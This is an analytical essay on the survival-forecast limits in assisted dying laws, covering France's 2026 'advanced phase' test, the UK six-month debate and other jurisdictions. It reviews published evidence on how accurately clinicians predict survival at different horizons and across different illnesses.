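- have a serious and incurable illness that threatens life and is either terminal or in an advanced phase, which the text defines as "entry into an irreversible process marked by the worsening of the sick person's health" (translated) that affects quality of life;
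- suffer because of the illness, in a way that treatment cannot relieve or that the person finds unbearable after refusing or stopping treatment, though psychological suffering alone is never enough;
- be able to express a free and informed choice.

One doctor decides, after meeting with at least one nurse or other care worker and a specialist in the illness who is not treating the patient. The specialist does not have to examine the patient if he thinks it unnecessary. Nobody has to estimate survival at any stage. If the patient confirms the request more than three months after the decision, the doctor must check again that the choice is free and informed, but the law does not require a routine reassessment of the illness.

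Support for the bill in the Assembly fell with each reading, according to the Senate committee's July summary. The Assembly passed it by 305 votes to 199 in May 2025, by 299 to 226 at second reading and by 295 to 232 at the next. It adopted the final text on 15 July 2026, under the rule that gives it the last word when the two houses disagree. Opponents then asked the Constitutional Council to strike the law down, arguing partly that its terms were too vague to apply fairly. The council upheld the law on 14 August. According to AP-HP's *Conseil Constitutionnel* (2026), a summary by the Paris public hospital group, the council found the access conditions neither imprecise nor ambiguous. Its three reservations concern adults under legal protection, pharmacists who object, and private institutions whose mission conflicts with assisted dying.

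The law appeared in the official journal on 19 August. Doctors could not yet use it because the government had not issued the decrees that set up the procedure and the body that will monitor it (AP-HP, *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026*, 2026).

### Other laws without a number

Canada, the usual precedent for removing a limit, never had one set in months. Its 2016 law required that the person's natural death be "reasonably foreseeable" and said that doctors did not need to give a specific prognosis. Quebec, which had its own law, required the person to be at the end of life. Two disabled people, Jean Truchon and Nicole Gladu, were suffering badly but were nowhere near death, and they challenged both tests. In 2019 the Superior Court of Quebec ruled in their favour and found the foreseeability test discriminatory. The federal parliament repealed that test in 2021.

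Sylvie Fortin, an anthropologist at the University of Montreal, gave HAS a more practical explanation of why Quebec dropped its test. She said that it was unworkable and harmful, and that some patients died before the procedure could start. HAS cited Quebec as a place that had abandoned a time-based prognosis. But the test that failed there was a vague phrase about the end of life, so Quebec is an awkward example for anyone who wants to replace a numerical limit with a vague phrase about the course of an illness.

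Canadian doctors also still have to make the forecast. If they think the person's natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, at least 90 days must pass before anyone can give the drug. Joachim Cohen, who studies end-of-life care in Brussels, told HAS that Belgian law similarly brings in a third doctor, either a psychiatrist or a specialist in the illness, when death is clearly not near. In both countries, as in Austria, the forecast decides how much procedure the patient goes through. This may be the best use lawmakers have found for an unreliable forecast, since a mistake leads to a delay or an extra consultation.

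The Australian Capital Territory's law, in force since November 2025, is closer to the French one. It applies to people whose condition is advanced, progressive and expected to cause death. "Advanced" means that the person's functioning and quality of life are declining, acceptable treatments have stopped helping, and the person is approaching the end of life. The last requirement brings back some notion of time.

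David Seymour, the ACT party leader who wrote New Zealand's law, first proposed a bill that would have covered people with grievous and incurable conditions as well as the dying. He narrowed it to people with six months to live because the Green Party would not vote for it otherwise. He has since pressed for removing the six-month rule, arguing that it excludes people who face years of suffering from degenerative disease. Liam McArthur made a similar concession in Scotland, without success. In both countries the limit was chosen to win votes, which is a poor reason to think it medically right but leaves open whether anything better exists.

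### Whether a stage of illness is any clearer

Critics of the French test say that it is as vague as the forecast it replaced and lets in far more people. They can cite HAS's background report, which concluded that "advanced phase" is commonly used in law, medicine and research but has no recognised definition, and that the stages doctors use to classify cancer or lung disease do not correspond to it. A review of 38 studies of people with several advanced illnesses at once found 44 different descriptions of that condition. The US National Cancer Institute notes that treatment can control some advanced cancers for many years.

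The Senate committee warned that the test could cover every metastatic cancer and people with several years to live. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Patrick Hetzel, a conservative MP, told colleagues in April 2025 that serious and incurable illness affects almost 14 million people in France.

Hetzel's figure is the weaker point, because it counts people who meet one part of one condition. Most of them are not in irreversible decline, and most do not have suffering that treatment cannot relieve. The committee's warning is harder to answer. A woman's breast cancer might have spread but stayed stable under treatment for two years. Her illness is incurable and threatens her life, and the treatment has made her life worse. Two careful doctors could disagree about whether she is in irreversible decline. They would agree that she does not meet a six-month limit, because nobody would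 expect her to die that soon.

A man with severe heart failure who has been in and out of hospital all year, a little weaker each time, might die next week or in two years. A six-month forecast is close to a guess, but no doctor would doubt that he is in irreversible decline. The stage test is therefore clearest for many of the patients whose survival is hard to forecast, and hardest to apply to those whose survival is easier to forecast. Which test is better depends on who is likely to ask. Cancer accounts for most requests in nearly every country, which favours a time limit, but the people with the strongest complaints against time limits mostly have other diseases.

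In their report, Vigier and colleagues tried to narrow the French test by reading "advanced or terminal" as a stage at which the illness no longer responds to available treatment and will cause death within a limited time, even if the date is uncertain. That would exclude the woman with stable cancer. But the law does not mention a limited time, and if doctors adopt this reading they will be forecasting survival again, without a specified period to judge against.

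Canada's figures give some idea of how many people qualify under a law with no fixed survival period. By the Senate committee's count, 15,343 people had an assisted death there in 2023, or 4.7% of all deaths. In Oregon the share is below 1%. Some of the gap comes from how the drug is given, since Canadian clinicians usually inject it and Oregon's patients must swallow it themselves. Canada's decision to stop requiring that death be reasonably foreseeable explains little of the gap, because only 622 of the 2023 cases, about 4%, involved people who would have failed that test. Most of Canada's growth has come under the earlier test, which had an end-of-life requirement but no fixed period.

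French doctors also worry about being prosecuted, because they are immune only if they keep to the law's conditions. *Aide à mourir* (2026), a statement by the French palliative care society (SFAP), points out that a doctor therefore loses this immunity if the patient has not reached the advanced phase. A doctor who certifies a six-month prognosis under Oregon's law can be wrong about the date of death and still have used reasonable judgment. A French court could ask whether the patient had reached an advanced phase, and experts reading the same notes might disagree.

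Supporters answer that the phrase has been in French law since 2016 without trouble. But that law uses it to decide matters such as when doctors may give painkillers that could shorten life, and a doctor who read it generously gave a suffering patient more relief. The constitutional ruling is a better answer, but it establishes only that the words are clear enough to be law, not that doctors in Lille and Marseille will apply them alike.

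A stage test is also harder to check afterwards. With a time limit, researchers can follow approved patients who never take the drug and see how many outlive the forecast. French doctors will not forecast survival time, but when they call a decline irreversible, they will still be predicting that the patient will not recover. The Senate committee noted that new treatments regularly work for patients whom doctors had thought beyond help. A patient whose decline is wrongly certified as irreversible could lose years of life.

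## The case against resting an irreversible decision on a forecast

Under a six-month limit, a patient may lose years of life by taking a lethal drug because of a wrong forecast. Critics of these limits usually also argue that doctors cannot apply the test reliably, that hearing "six months" can itself bring on the wish to die, and that legislators will eventually move a line nobody can justify. Speakers in the British debates often treated these claims as one argument, but the claims rest on different evidence, and people who accept the same claim can want opposite laws.

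Most of the critics think the limit reassures the public more than it protects patients. In Sleeman and Ahmedzai's exchange, Sleeman objects that calling the limit a safeguard implies that people with a short prognosis are less vulnerable than those with a long one, which she says is clinically untrue.

### Whether doctors can apply the test

Scott Murray, an emeritus professor at the University of Edinburgh with more than 30 years' experience as a GP, made the practical case in a March 2025 BMJ editorial with Simon Etkind, who teaches palliative care at Cambridge. In an article by the Usher Institute (2025), Murray summarised the case by saying that no valid tool, test or examination allows a clinician to state "reliably and safely" that a patient will die within six months.

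Murray and Etkind also doubted that doctors would know what Leadbeater's bill asked of them. Schadenberg (2025), in *Prognostic criteria are inaccurate for 6 month terminal prognosis*, quotes their point that "reasonably" expected to die could mean more likely than not, or could cover a much wider range of prognoses. This problem would remain even if doctors forecast perfectly. Suppose two doctors agree that a patient has a 40% chance of dying within six months. One refuses her because she will probably live longer, and the other approves her because he thinks 40% is high enough for her death to be reasonably expected. Parliament could settle this by specifying a probability, but doctors would then have to defend a precise figure.

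The editorial's main statistic is weaker than its argument. Of patients whose death within a year would not surprise their clinician, only 37% died in that time. Schadenberg, who runs the Euthanasia Prevention Coalition, takes this to mean that 37% of 12-month predictions are accurate. But clinicians who would not be surprised by a death have not predicted it. Sleeman's figure of 46%, from about 6,500 estimates of survival, is more relevant to the legal question.

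She also told The Telegraph that she would never say "six months or fewer" to a patient, and that the most precise she would be is "probably measured in months, or long months". Sielicki quotes the interview in *UK medical experts warn 'terminal' diagnosis is poor standard*. To sign a six-month certificate, she would have to put in writing a more precise forecast than she would give a patient.

Baroness Murphy, a crossbench peer, answered this kind of objection in the Lords in March 2026. According to Parallel Parliament, she said the words "can reasonably be expected" did not require a definite diagnosis or agreement on any particular number of months. That is a good answer to the charge that the bill demanded the impossible, but her reading makes the test less protective, because the more loosely doctors read the phrase, the more patients with a long time to live will qualify. The Association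 for Palliative Medicine, quoted in the Morning Star, called prognosis "problematic and yet fundamental to its safety".

Murray has continued to make this argument. The Usher Institute's 2026 publications include an article he and two colleagues wrote for The Times, headlined "Six months to live limit for assisted dying would be pure guesswork". In August, *Palliative care expert challenges governments over six-month timeframe for assisted suicide patients* (Eyte, 2026) reported the same challenge in nearly the words Murray had used a year earlier. "Pure guesswork" goes too far, because a doctor may know that one patient is much more likely than another to die within six months and still be unable to say which patients will.

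### Years given up by mistake

Lord Falconer, who sponsored the bill in the Lords, accepted that some patients given six months might live nearer eight, according to the Conservative peer Lord Hamilton. Few people on either side would mind an error of that size. Hamilton was worried about cases like that of his colleague Lord Polak, whose doctors had told him 32 years earlier that he had six months to live. The oncologist Chris Parker told The Telegraph he had little doubt that some patients given six months would choose an assisted death when they would otherwise have lived well for years.

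These stories show that very large errors happen, but not how often, because nobody can check the forecast of a patient who has taken the drug. For that reason, CARE, a Christian campaign group, calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy.

At least one of the best-known cases was an error of diagnosis rather than prognosis. Peter Sefton-Williams, a retired journalist, came close to seeking an assisted death after two London specialists told him he had motor neurone disease and six months to live. They were wrong about the disease, according to Live Action News' *Doctors said he'd die a slow, painful death in six months*. A law with no time limit might also have made him eligible, because his doctors believed he had an incurable and fatal illness. His experience is a reason to check diagnoses, or to oppose assisted dying altogether, but not to prefer one time limit to another.

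When Hamilton told the Lords that people with six months to live "should apply", Baroness Hayter corrected him, saying that they could apply (Parallel Parliament). Approved patients can also wait. Someone who has years left may notice that she is not getting worse and decide not to take the drug, so the option to wait should protect best against the largest forecasting errors. It does less for a patient who acts early because she fears losing the strength to swallow the drug or the capacity to confirm her request.

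The harm done by a wrong forecast also depends on why the patient asked. Two Conservative peers disagreed about patients' reasons in a January 2026 debate, reproduced on Parallel Parliament. Lord Markham said people would apply because they were within six months of death, and that they desperately wanted to live. Lord Moylan objected that the bill's own sponsor treated the prognosis as a condition for entering the process, and that it need not be the reason for the request.

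If Markham is right, a wrong forecast means the patient's reason for dying was mistaken, and she would probably have withdrawn her request had she known the truth. If the sponsor is right, a patient in constant pain might have made the same request whether she had four months to live or two years. A mistaken forecast then matters less, but it is also harder to see why the law should require a forecast.

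Many supporters care more about suffering than about the date of death. Richard Osborne, an oncologist who looked after almost 10,000 patients, is on the board of the campaign group My Death, My Decision and stresses that even excellent care cannot relieve every form of suffering. In *Statistics and Assisted Dying*, the statistician Spiegelhalter (2026) writes that after ten years with prostate cancer he would like some control over how he dies, for his family's sake as well as his own.

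The Westminster bill did not require patients to be suffering, or doctors to ask them why they wanted to die. *The Lords must fix the dangerous assisted dying bill* (Thomas, 2025) reports that MPs voted down an amendment that would have required doctors to ask. A doctor could therefore approve a patient without finding out whether her request depended on the forecast.

### What hearing "six months" does to a patient

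In *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death*, Wilson Jones (2026) draws on three decades as a psychiatrist, including years in a hospice, to describe a terminal diagnosis as a profound psychological event. Patients may become depressed, hopeless, afraid of dependence and convinced that they are a burden, and these feelings can change dramatically even when the illness does not. She cites estimates that between 25% and 77% of terminally ill people have major depression. The wide range suggests that researchers were measuring different things, but even the lowest estimate is a quarter of patients. Preston and Ost report in *The assisted dying bill continues through UK parliament with legal momentum* that the Royal College of Psychiatrists, which is neutral on assisted dying in principle, opposed the bill partly because terminal illness is a risk factor for suicide.

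This evidence is mostly about the distress of knowing one is terminally ill, which people would feel under any law. Thomas, a doctor who supports assisted dying in principle, argues against the limit itself. Her patients already talk of feeling "cast on the scrap heap" after a terminal diagnosis, and she thinks the bill would confirm what they fear. Once any doctor thought a patient was in the last six months, doctors could suggest assisted dying unprompted, and the patient's wish to die would no longer lead to the usual medical response. Thomas does not otherwise recommend Switzerland's approach, but she sees an advantage in its not singling out certain patients as eligible.

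Her argument rests on clinical experience. Testing it would mean comparing patients who had heard a figure with similar patients who had not. Thomas reports that feeling like a burden was a reason in up to 59% of assisted deaths in some countries, and Doré (2026), in a fact sheet for the Association for Palliative Medicine, gives 42% for Oregon. These figures do not settle the question either, because someone can feel like a burden for years before a doctor gives a six-month prognosis.

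A wrong forecast can make a patient eligible for assisted dying and also give her a reason to ask for it. An assessment of her mental capacity would probably not detect the error, because she may be reasoning well from a false belief. Supporters can reply that people often reconsider how they want to die when they learn that death is near, and that a wish based on true information is no less free because a forecast prompted it. This seems right if the forecast is sound and the patient is not depressed.

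Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman (2026) argue in *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill CLADD briefing June 2026* that palliative care can ease the wish for a hastened death, so without it some people who might otherwise choose to live will have help to die. The bill relied on doctors offering a referral, which patients may refuse because they misunderstand what palliative care is. However, most Australians who seek assisted dying receive palliative care. A legislator who shared the briefing's concern could require a palliative care assessment without changing the time limit.

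### A line that nobody can justify

Sleeman and Chalmers disagreed about legalising assisted dying, but in *Assisted dying* (2019) they both criticised the six-month rule. Their example was Omid T, who had multiple system atrophy, a degenerative brain disease, and died in Switzerland in 2018 to avoid a slow decline. An Oregon-style law would have excluded him because he was likely to suffer for longer, and they called this exclusion discriminatory.

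They suggest that campaigners accepted the rule because the public cares whether an illness is terminal. In the 2005 British Social Attitudes survey, support for assisted dying was 80% when the illness was terminal and 45% when it was incurable and painful but not terminal. That is good evidence that people distinguish between the dying and the chronically ill, but not that they would put the boundary at six months.

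Dignity in Dying has defended a six-month limit for assisted dying while accepting a longer one for welfare benefits, arguing that people need extra money earlier than they need the option of an assisted death. In *Government to review "Terminal Illness" definition* (2019), My Death, My Decision agreed that people need the money earlier, but replied that this did not explain why assisted dying needs a fixed limit or why that limit should be six months.

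Many legal lines are arbitrary in their exact position. A person is no fitter to vote on her 18th birthday than the day before, but the law has to set an age. Supporters can justify a survival limit in the same way, by the principle that the state should help only with a death that is already close. They can also reply to Sleeman and Chalmers that a person with years to live has more to lose from a mistaken choice. That is a reason for caution, though it will not satisfy someone like Omid T, who knew what he was giving up.

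Opponents expect the limit to change. Schadenberg thinks it is there to make the law look rigorous, and predicts that legislators will later remove it. CARE asks why it should be rational to die with five months left but not with seven, and expects people just outside the limit to go to court.

Canada is the best evidence for that prediction. In *Carter* in 2015, its Supreme Court struck down the ban on assisted dying for competent adults with a grievous and irremediable condition that caused intolerable suffering, according to the Parliament of Canada. The court based the right on suffering, but the foreseeable-death requirement that legislators added in 2016 concerned closeness to death. That mismatch left the requirement open to the challenge that ended it in Quebec in 2019. Oregon's voters approved a narrower permission, and the US Supreme Court held in 1997 that the Constitution contains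 no right to assisted suicide. Patients outside Oregon's limit have therefore had much less basis for a lawsuit.

In October 2026 Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, announced further legislation, which would let people with dementia and similar conditions request an assisted death in advance, as Quebec already does (Ireland (2026), in *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID*). Because this would change when a person can consent, not how close to death she must be, it supports the view that assisted dying laws widen, but not the narrower claim that they widen because a time limit is arbitrary.

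Owen and colleagues point out that people with chronic conditions such as diabetes could also become eligible by stopping treatment. Doctors might then forecast death quite accurately, and someone who could have lived for decades would qualify. Parliament could prevent this only by denying assisted dying to people who refuse treatment, including those whose treatment is painful and burdensome.

### The same objections, opposite conclusions

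Dropping the time limit would answer some of these objections and not others.

| Objection | Who makes it | Would dropping the limit answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors cannot apply the test reliably | Murray and Etkind, Sleeman | Largely, though doctors would have to apply whatever test replaced it |
| Patients may give up years by mistake | Hamilton, Parker, CARE | No; more of those eligible would have years to lose |
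| Hearing "six months" shapes the wish to die | Wilson Jones, Thomas | Only in part; patients would still hear a prognosis |
| Legislators or courts will move an arbitrary line | Sleeman, Schadenberg, CARE | Yes, by removing it at once, which is what most opponents fear |

Schadenberg and CARE reject assisted dying outright, and they treat each flaw in the limit as another reason to have no law. Lord Rees, who backed an earlier Westminster bill, wanted a right to assisted dying without the limit. In PoliticsHome's *It is time for us to respect public opinion*, he argued that the choices of people facing incurable suffering deserve equal respect whatever their life expectancy. My Death, My Decision campaigns for such a law. At one of its events, the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh said that a six-month limit could make legalisation less likely, according to the group's *Arbitrary six month limit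 for assisted dying would weaken arguments for reform*. In Scotland, Liam McArthur judged that a limit would make legalisation more likely, but his bill failed.

Others fit neither camp. Thomas wants Parliament to decide first whether assisted dying is a last resort for suffering or a right to choose when to die, since each would need a different law. Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman are neutral on legalisation and asked MPs to pause for an independent review. Murray once signed an article with Baroness Finlay, a palliative care doctor and leading opponent of assisted dying, urging its supporters to stop medicalising what is largely a social issue (Finlay, Camden-Smith and colleagues). His editorial with Etkind is more cautious. They call for evidence on whether doctors can apply a prognosis test consistently and safely, and for good palliative care whether or not patients have access to assisted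 dying.

Rees can accept that some people would give up years of life, if they do so knowingly. But a patient deciding whether to ask for the drug will usually want to know how long she has, and even under a law with no time limit she would rely on her doctors' forecast.

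## How accurate clinicians are at each horizon

One of the largest tests of clinicians' survival forecasts comes from London. The city's health services used to share an electronic record, Coordinate My Care, which let urgent care staff see what seriously ill patients wanted at the end of life. Clinicians also entered a likely prognosis of "days", "weeks", "months", "year", "years" or "undefined". *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (Orlovic, Droney and colleagues, 2023) compared the first forecast for each of 98,187 adults with the date of death, if the patient had died.

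The menu did not define its terms, so the researchers later defined "days" as fewer than 14 days, "weeks" as 14 to 59 days and "months" as 60 to 364 days, and merged "year" with "years". By these definitions, clinicians chose the right category for 62% of patients, and they were much more accurate at the two ends of the range than in the middle.

| Forecast | People | Died sooner | Forecast right | Lived longer | Dead by the end of the period |
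|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days (under 14 days) | 3,260 | – | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| Weeks (14 to 59 days) | 12,457 | 35% | 32% | 33% | 67% |
| Months (60 to 364 days) | 27,123 | 30% | 32% | 37% | 63% |
| A year or more | 55,347 | 17% | 83% | – | – |

Across the whole group, 23% of patients died sooner than their clinicians forecast and 15% lived longer. Much of this apparent optimism comes from the mix of forecasts. More than half were for a year or more, and such a forecast can be wrong only if the patient dies too soon. Among the 39,580 people given "weeks" or "months", 32% died sooner than forecast and 36% lived longer.

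Nearly half of the patients (48,247) were still alive when the researchers extracted the data in April 2021. The researchers counted all of them as having lived a year or more, although some had joined the system only a few months before. If a doctor entered "months" for a woman in December 2020 and she was alive in April, the forecast counted as an error, even though it might still have come true. A forecast of "years" for her would have counted as a success after only four months. This method raises the 83% in the bottom row and lowers the 32% for "months".

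Including people followed for less than a year probably had little effect on the results. To check whether Covid-19 had distorted the results, Orlovic and colleagues repeated the analysis without records opened after the pandemic began in March 2020. This also removed nearly everyone followed for less than a year, and accuracy did not change. They also left out 10,237 people with no recorded prognosis, 82% of whom had died. If clinicians recorded no prognosis when they were least sure, the results slightly overstate their accuracy.

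### The 32% figure

The figure of 32% has become a common argument against the six-month limit. The Society for the Protection of Unborn Children (SPUC), a British anti-abortion group that also opposes assisted dying, says in *Six months to live* that only 32% of doctors gave an accurate prognosis. The figure is a share of forecasts, not of doctors. It also doesn't measure accuracy at six months, because a forecast of "months" covered deaths from day 60 to day 364. Such a forecast counted as wrong for a patient who died on day 50, although she died within six months, and as correct for one who died on day 300, although she lived past six months.

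A category in the middle is also easier to miss than one at the end. A forecast of "days" is wrong only if the patient lives longer, while a forecast of "months" is also wrong if the patient dies sooner. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports on 1,833 people with advanced cancer recently referred to palliative care in England and Wales. Doctors forecast that 99 of them would die in the third week, and only 11 (11%) did. Of the 335 patients doctors expected to die within three weeks, 226 (67%) did. The second figure is higher because it counts a death at any time in the three weeks as correct, so it is not a sign of greater skill.

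A legal limit, like the count of deaths within three weeks, depends on whether a patient dies by a certain date. The last column of the London table shows clinicians' accuracy on that kind of forecast, which falls gradually as the horizon lengthens, from 74% for "days" to 67% for "weeks" and 63% for "months". Clinicians are still less accurate at the middle horizons, but the drop from 74% to 32% comes mostly from how the categories are defined.

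Older studies are also hard to compare. White, Reid and colleagues (2016) reviewed 42 studies in *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* and found that the share of category forecasts that were right ranged from 23% to 78%, wide enough to support almost any view of doctors' accuracy. The number of categories does not explain the spread by itself, since the shares were 78% and 32% in two studies that offered clinicians two categories, and 73% and 34% in two that offered seven. The studies also set the category boundaries in different places and followed different patients, and the reviewers judged them too different to combine into an average.

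Orlovic and colleagues' table shows 42,840 people whom clinicians expected to live less than a year, of whom 30,726, or 72%, died in that time. This figure seems closer to the legal question. The paper's text gives it as 77%, using a total of 39,840, which is probably a slip. By coincidence, 77% is also the share of the 40,153 patients who died within a year for whom clinicians had forecast it.

These two percentages are the positive predictive value and the sensitivity of the London forecasts at 12 months, the limit that Queensland uses and Victoria will adopt. Using clinicians' first forecasts to apply a 12-month limit to these patients would have wrongly admitted 12,114 people and wrongly excluded 9,427.

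The London data allow only a rough estimate of accuracy at six months. About half of the people given a prognosis of "months" had died by day 146, and 63% had died within a year, so the share who died within six months lies between those figures. Including the people given "days" or "weeks", between 58% and 72% of everyone whom clinicians expected to live less than a year died within six months. Doctors applying a six-month limit would probably do better, because they would refuse some of the patients they expected to live nine or ten months.

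### Forecasts tested at six months

Only a few researchers have tested forecasts at exactly six months, nearly all in people with cancer. *Voluntary assisted dying* (Nahm, Stockler and Kiely, 2022), an Australian paper, combined six studies in which oncologists had estimated how long each patient would live. The oncologists estimated less than six months for 182 of the 1,057 patients, and 127 of them (70%) died within six months.

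This is probably the best single figure for a six-month certificate in cancer, though the oncologists were answering a slightly different question. They were asked what median survival they would expect in a group of similar patients, not whether the individual patient would die within six months. Many of the patients had joined clinical trials, and Nahm and colleagues point out that such people tend to live longer than those who ask for assisted dying. Doctors assessing the sicker group would probably score higher.

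The oncologists' estimates were well calibrated, in that about as many patients lived longer than expected as lived shorter, but they were imprecise. Fewer than 30% of the estimates fell within a third of the actual survival time, and between 5% and 10% of patients lived more than three times as long as their oncologist expected. An earlier study, *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005), found the same combination. Oncologists estimated worst-case, most likely and best-case survival for each of 102 patients with incurable cancer, and the three estimates were well calibrated across the group.

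The most favourable result comes from South Korea, where Jung, Hiratsuka and colleagues (2024) asked eight oncologists at one hospital how many weeks each of 200 outpatients with advanced cancer had left (*Clinicians’ Prediction of Survival Is Most Useful for Palliative Care Referral*). The AUROC was 0.82 at six months and 0.80 at three. Earlier studies had found an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 for patients with a few months to live. White and colleagues cite a small cancer study in which doctors scored 0.75 at three months and 0.57 at a year, barely better than chance.

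The Korean oncologists had a hard group of patients to rank, because the study took only people they expected to live between one month and a year, which excluded most of the easy cases at either end. Jung and colleagues suggest that the oncologists did well because they also provide their patients' palliative care and so know them for longer. That is plausible, but eight doctors in one hospital are too few to show it.

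Even with these forecasts, a six-month limit would have wrongly admitted 40 of the 200 patients and wrongly excluded 12. The published percentages imply that 80 patients died within six months. The oncologists had forecast 108 such deaths and were right about 68 of them, which gives a positive predictive value of 63% and a sensitivity of 85%.

Jung and colleagues also report good calibration, even though 108 deaths were forecast and 80 occurred. The likely explanation is that, after they knew who had died, they used a regression model to convert each estimate in weeks into a probability. The model's probabilities matched the outcomes, but the oncologists' own estimates were too pessimistic. *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, which appears to describe the same 200 people, reports that the estimates were too short for 43.5% of the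 patients and too long for 23%, and that 64 patients were alive after a year although their oncologists had expected them to die within it.

*How accurate is clinical prognostication by oncologists during routine practice* (Kupf, Thanner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training improves doctors' forecasts. Eighteen doctors at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, assessed 736 cancer patients as they went home. In the first month, 72.6% of the doctors' answers to a six-month surprise question were right. They then received a lecture and a brochure with survival figures for 21 cancers, which taught them to start from the figures for similar patients and adjust for each patient. By the last month, 84.3% of their answers were right, and both trainees and experienced oncologists had improved.

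The researchers had no untrained comparison group, and they changed the question when they introduced the training. Instead of asking whether the doctor would be surprised by a death, they asked whether the patient was more likely than not to be alive in six months. Some of the improvement may come from the new wording, which is also closer to the standard in a six-month law. The score combines correct forecasts of survival and death, and because median survival was two and a half years, many of them were forecasts of survival. A high score therefore does not show that doctors were right about most of the patients they expected to die.

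When the same doctors estimated how long similar patients would live, only 25.9% of their estimates fell within a third of the actual survival time, and training made no significant difference. Depending on the measure, then, these doctors were right 84% or 26% of the time. The 84% figure is closer to the legal question, while the 26% figure is closer to what patients usually want to know.

Doctors can also use a prognostic tool, a score that combines facts such as how well the patient moves about and the results of blood tests. *A review of the utility of prognostic tools in predicting 6-month mortality* (Treleaven, Komesaroff and colleagues, 2023) looked for tools that might help doctors apply Victoria's six-month limit to cancer patients. It concluded that the tools still left the prognosis uncertain and worked better over weeks to months than at six months. Pullicino (2025), in *Commentary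 on "A review of the utility of prognostic tools"*, reports that the review covered 17 tools. With the most accurate, 75.0% of patients with a high score died within six months, but so did 34.4% of those with a low score. Pullicino, a priest and retired neurologist, considers assisted dying immoral however accurate the forecast, but the figures are close to what oncologists achieve unaided. In Regensburg, the electronic tools did worse than the doctors.

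Patrick Stone, a retired professor of palliative care at University College London, worked on the London study, the 2022 cancer study and the 2016 review. He told a columnist in The Straits Times' *On assisted dying, are we really any good at predicting survival?* (2024) that nobody can reliably identify the people who will die within six months, or within a year, and certainly not well enough for the law to treat the forecast as a safeguard. Positive predictive values of 63% and 70% support his view if a safeguard has to keep out nearly everyone who would live longer. They don't support the stronger claim that doctors are guessing, because in the Korean study 63% of the patients whom the oncologists picked out died within six months, compared with 40% of all the patients. Treleaven and colleagues also found it hard to settle how accurate a forecast must be to count as a safeguard, and survival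 data can't settle that question.

### Being unsurprised by a death

Stone is also the source of a figure that critics of the six-month limit often use, which Katherine Sleeman quotes as 46% of about 6,500 estimates of survival. The figure comes from answers to the surprise question, so it matches the legal question less closely than her wording suggests. Merriman, in *Doctors wrongly predicting how long terminally ill patients have left*, explains that Stone took it from his 2017 review, which collected more than 25,000 answers to the surprise question, asked about periods of six to 12 months. Clinicians answered no 6,495 times, and 3,516 of those patients survived the period, so 46% died.

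Merriman then reports that a "no" meant the clinician would be surprised if the patient lived, but it meant only that the clinician would not be surprised if the patient died. The figure also combines six-month and one-year horizons. It is therefore a poor guide to how often doctors would be wrong when they certify that a patient will probably die within six months. The true error rate is likely lower.

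The latest review of the surprise question gives a similar result. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, combined 56 groups of patients, 68,829 people in all, most of whom researchers followed for a year. When clinicians said they would not be surprised if a patient died, 40% of those patients did die (the positive predictive value). These answers identified 69% of all the patients who died (the sensitivity). When clinicians said they would be surprised, 89% of the patients survived. The question is therefore better at ruling out an early death than at forecasting one.

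The averages hide large differences between settings. In a South African study of 43 people in hospital with cancer, doctors said they would not be surprised if 21 of them died within six months, and 18 of those 21 did. At a heart clinic in Colombia, doctors gave the same answer about 83 of 174 outpatients over a year, and 17 of the 83 died. The positive predictive value was therefore 86% in the South African study and 20% in the Colombian one. Most of the gap comes from how ill the patients were, since 63% of all the South African patients died within the period, compared with 11% of the Colombian patients. Gupta and colleagues found that the question worked best with patients at high risk of death, over shorter horizons, in hospital and with more experienced clinicians.

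Britain's fast-track benefits form uses a version of the question of whether a patient's death would surprise the doctor, and a positive predictive value of around 40% does little harm there. No assisted dying law uses this question. But if doctors applying a six-month limit ask it in practice, they will admit many more people than the statute covers.

Individual doctors also differ in accuracy. *The ‘Surprise’ Question in Haemato-Oncology*, a German study of patients with blood cancers and solid tumours, found that the doctor who made the assessment affected the chance that it was right, even after adjusting for the patient's age, type of disease and date of death. One doctor's answers matched the outcome for 74 of 79 patients. White and colleagues found no profession or speciality that consistently forecast better than the others, but individuals within each may still differ in skill. Under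 a law that relies on two doctors, choosing a specialist therefore does not guarantee a better forecast.

### Cancer and other illnesses

Doctors are commonly thought to forecast death better in cancer than in other diseases, and the London figures seem to confirm this. In the first three percentage columns of the table below, every forecast of less than a year counts as a forecast of death within 12 months.

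| Main illness | Died within a year | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | AUROC of the yes-or-no forecast | Median survival of people given "months" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 71% | 84% | 89% | 0.73 | 83 days |
| Dementia and frailty | 36% | 58% | 66% | 0.69 | 395 days |
| Heart disease | 27% | 62% | 63% | 0.74 | 308 days |
| Respiratory disease | 30% | 64% | 66% | 0.75 | 220 days |

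When clinicians expected a patient to die within a year, they were right for 84% of cancer patients but only 58% of patients with dementia or frailty. But the AUROC, which does not depend on how many patients die, is about the same for cancer, heart disease and respiratory disease. Cancer's advantage arises mostly because 71% of the cancer patients died within the year. Clinicians predicted death within a year for about three quarters of the cancer patients and were usually right, but they recognised only 57% of those who lived longer.

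This comparison is rough because the AUROC also depends on how varied the patients are. A mix of people with mild heart disease and people close to death is easier to rank than a group who are all gravely ill. Still, the comparison suggests that a cancer specialist's record is not due to skill alone, and that the same specialist would look less accurate with patients who had longer to live.

The last column of the table shows a larger difference. Half of the cancer patients given "months" died within 83 days. For people with dementia or frailty the median was 395 days, longer than the forecast allowed, although Orlovic and colleagues write that the median fell within the expected range for every illness. People with dementia decline slowly, while people with heart or lung disease tend to have sudden crises from which they may or may not recover. Cancer patients more often have a short, steep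 decline at the end, which a doctor can recognise.

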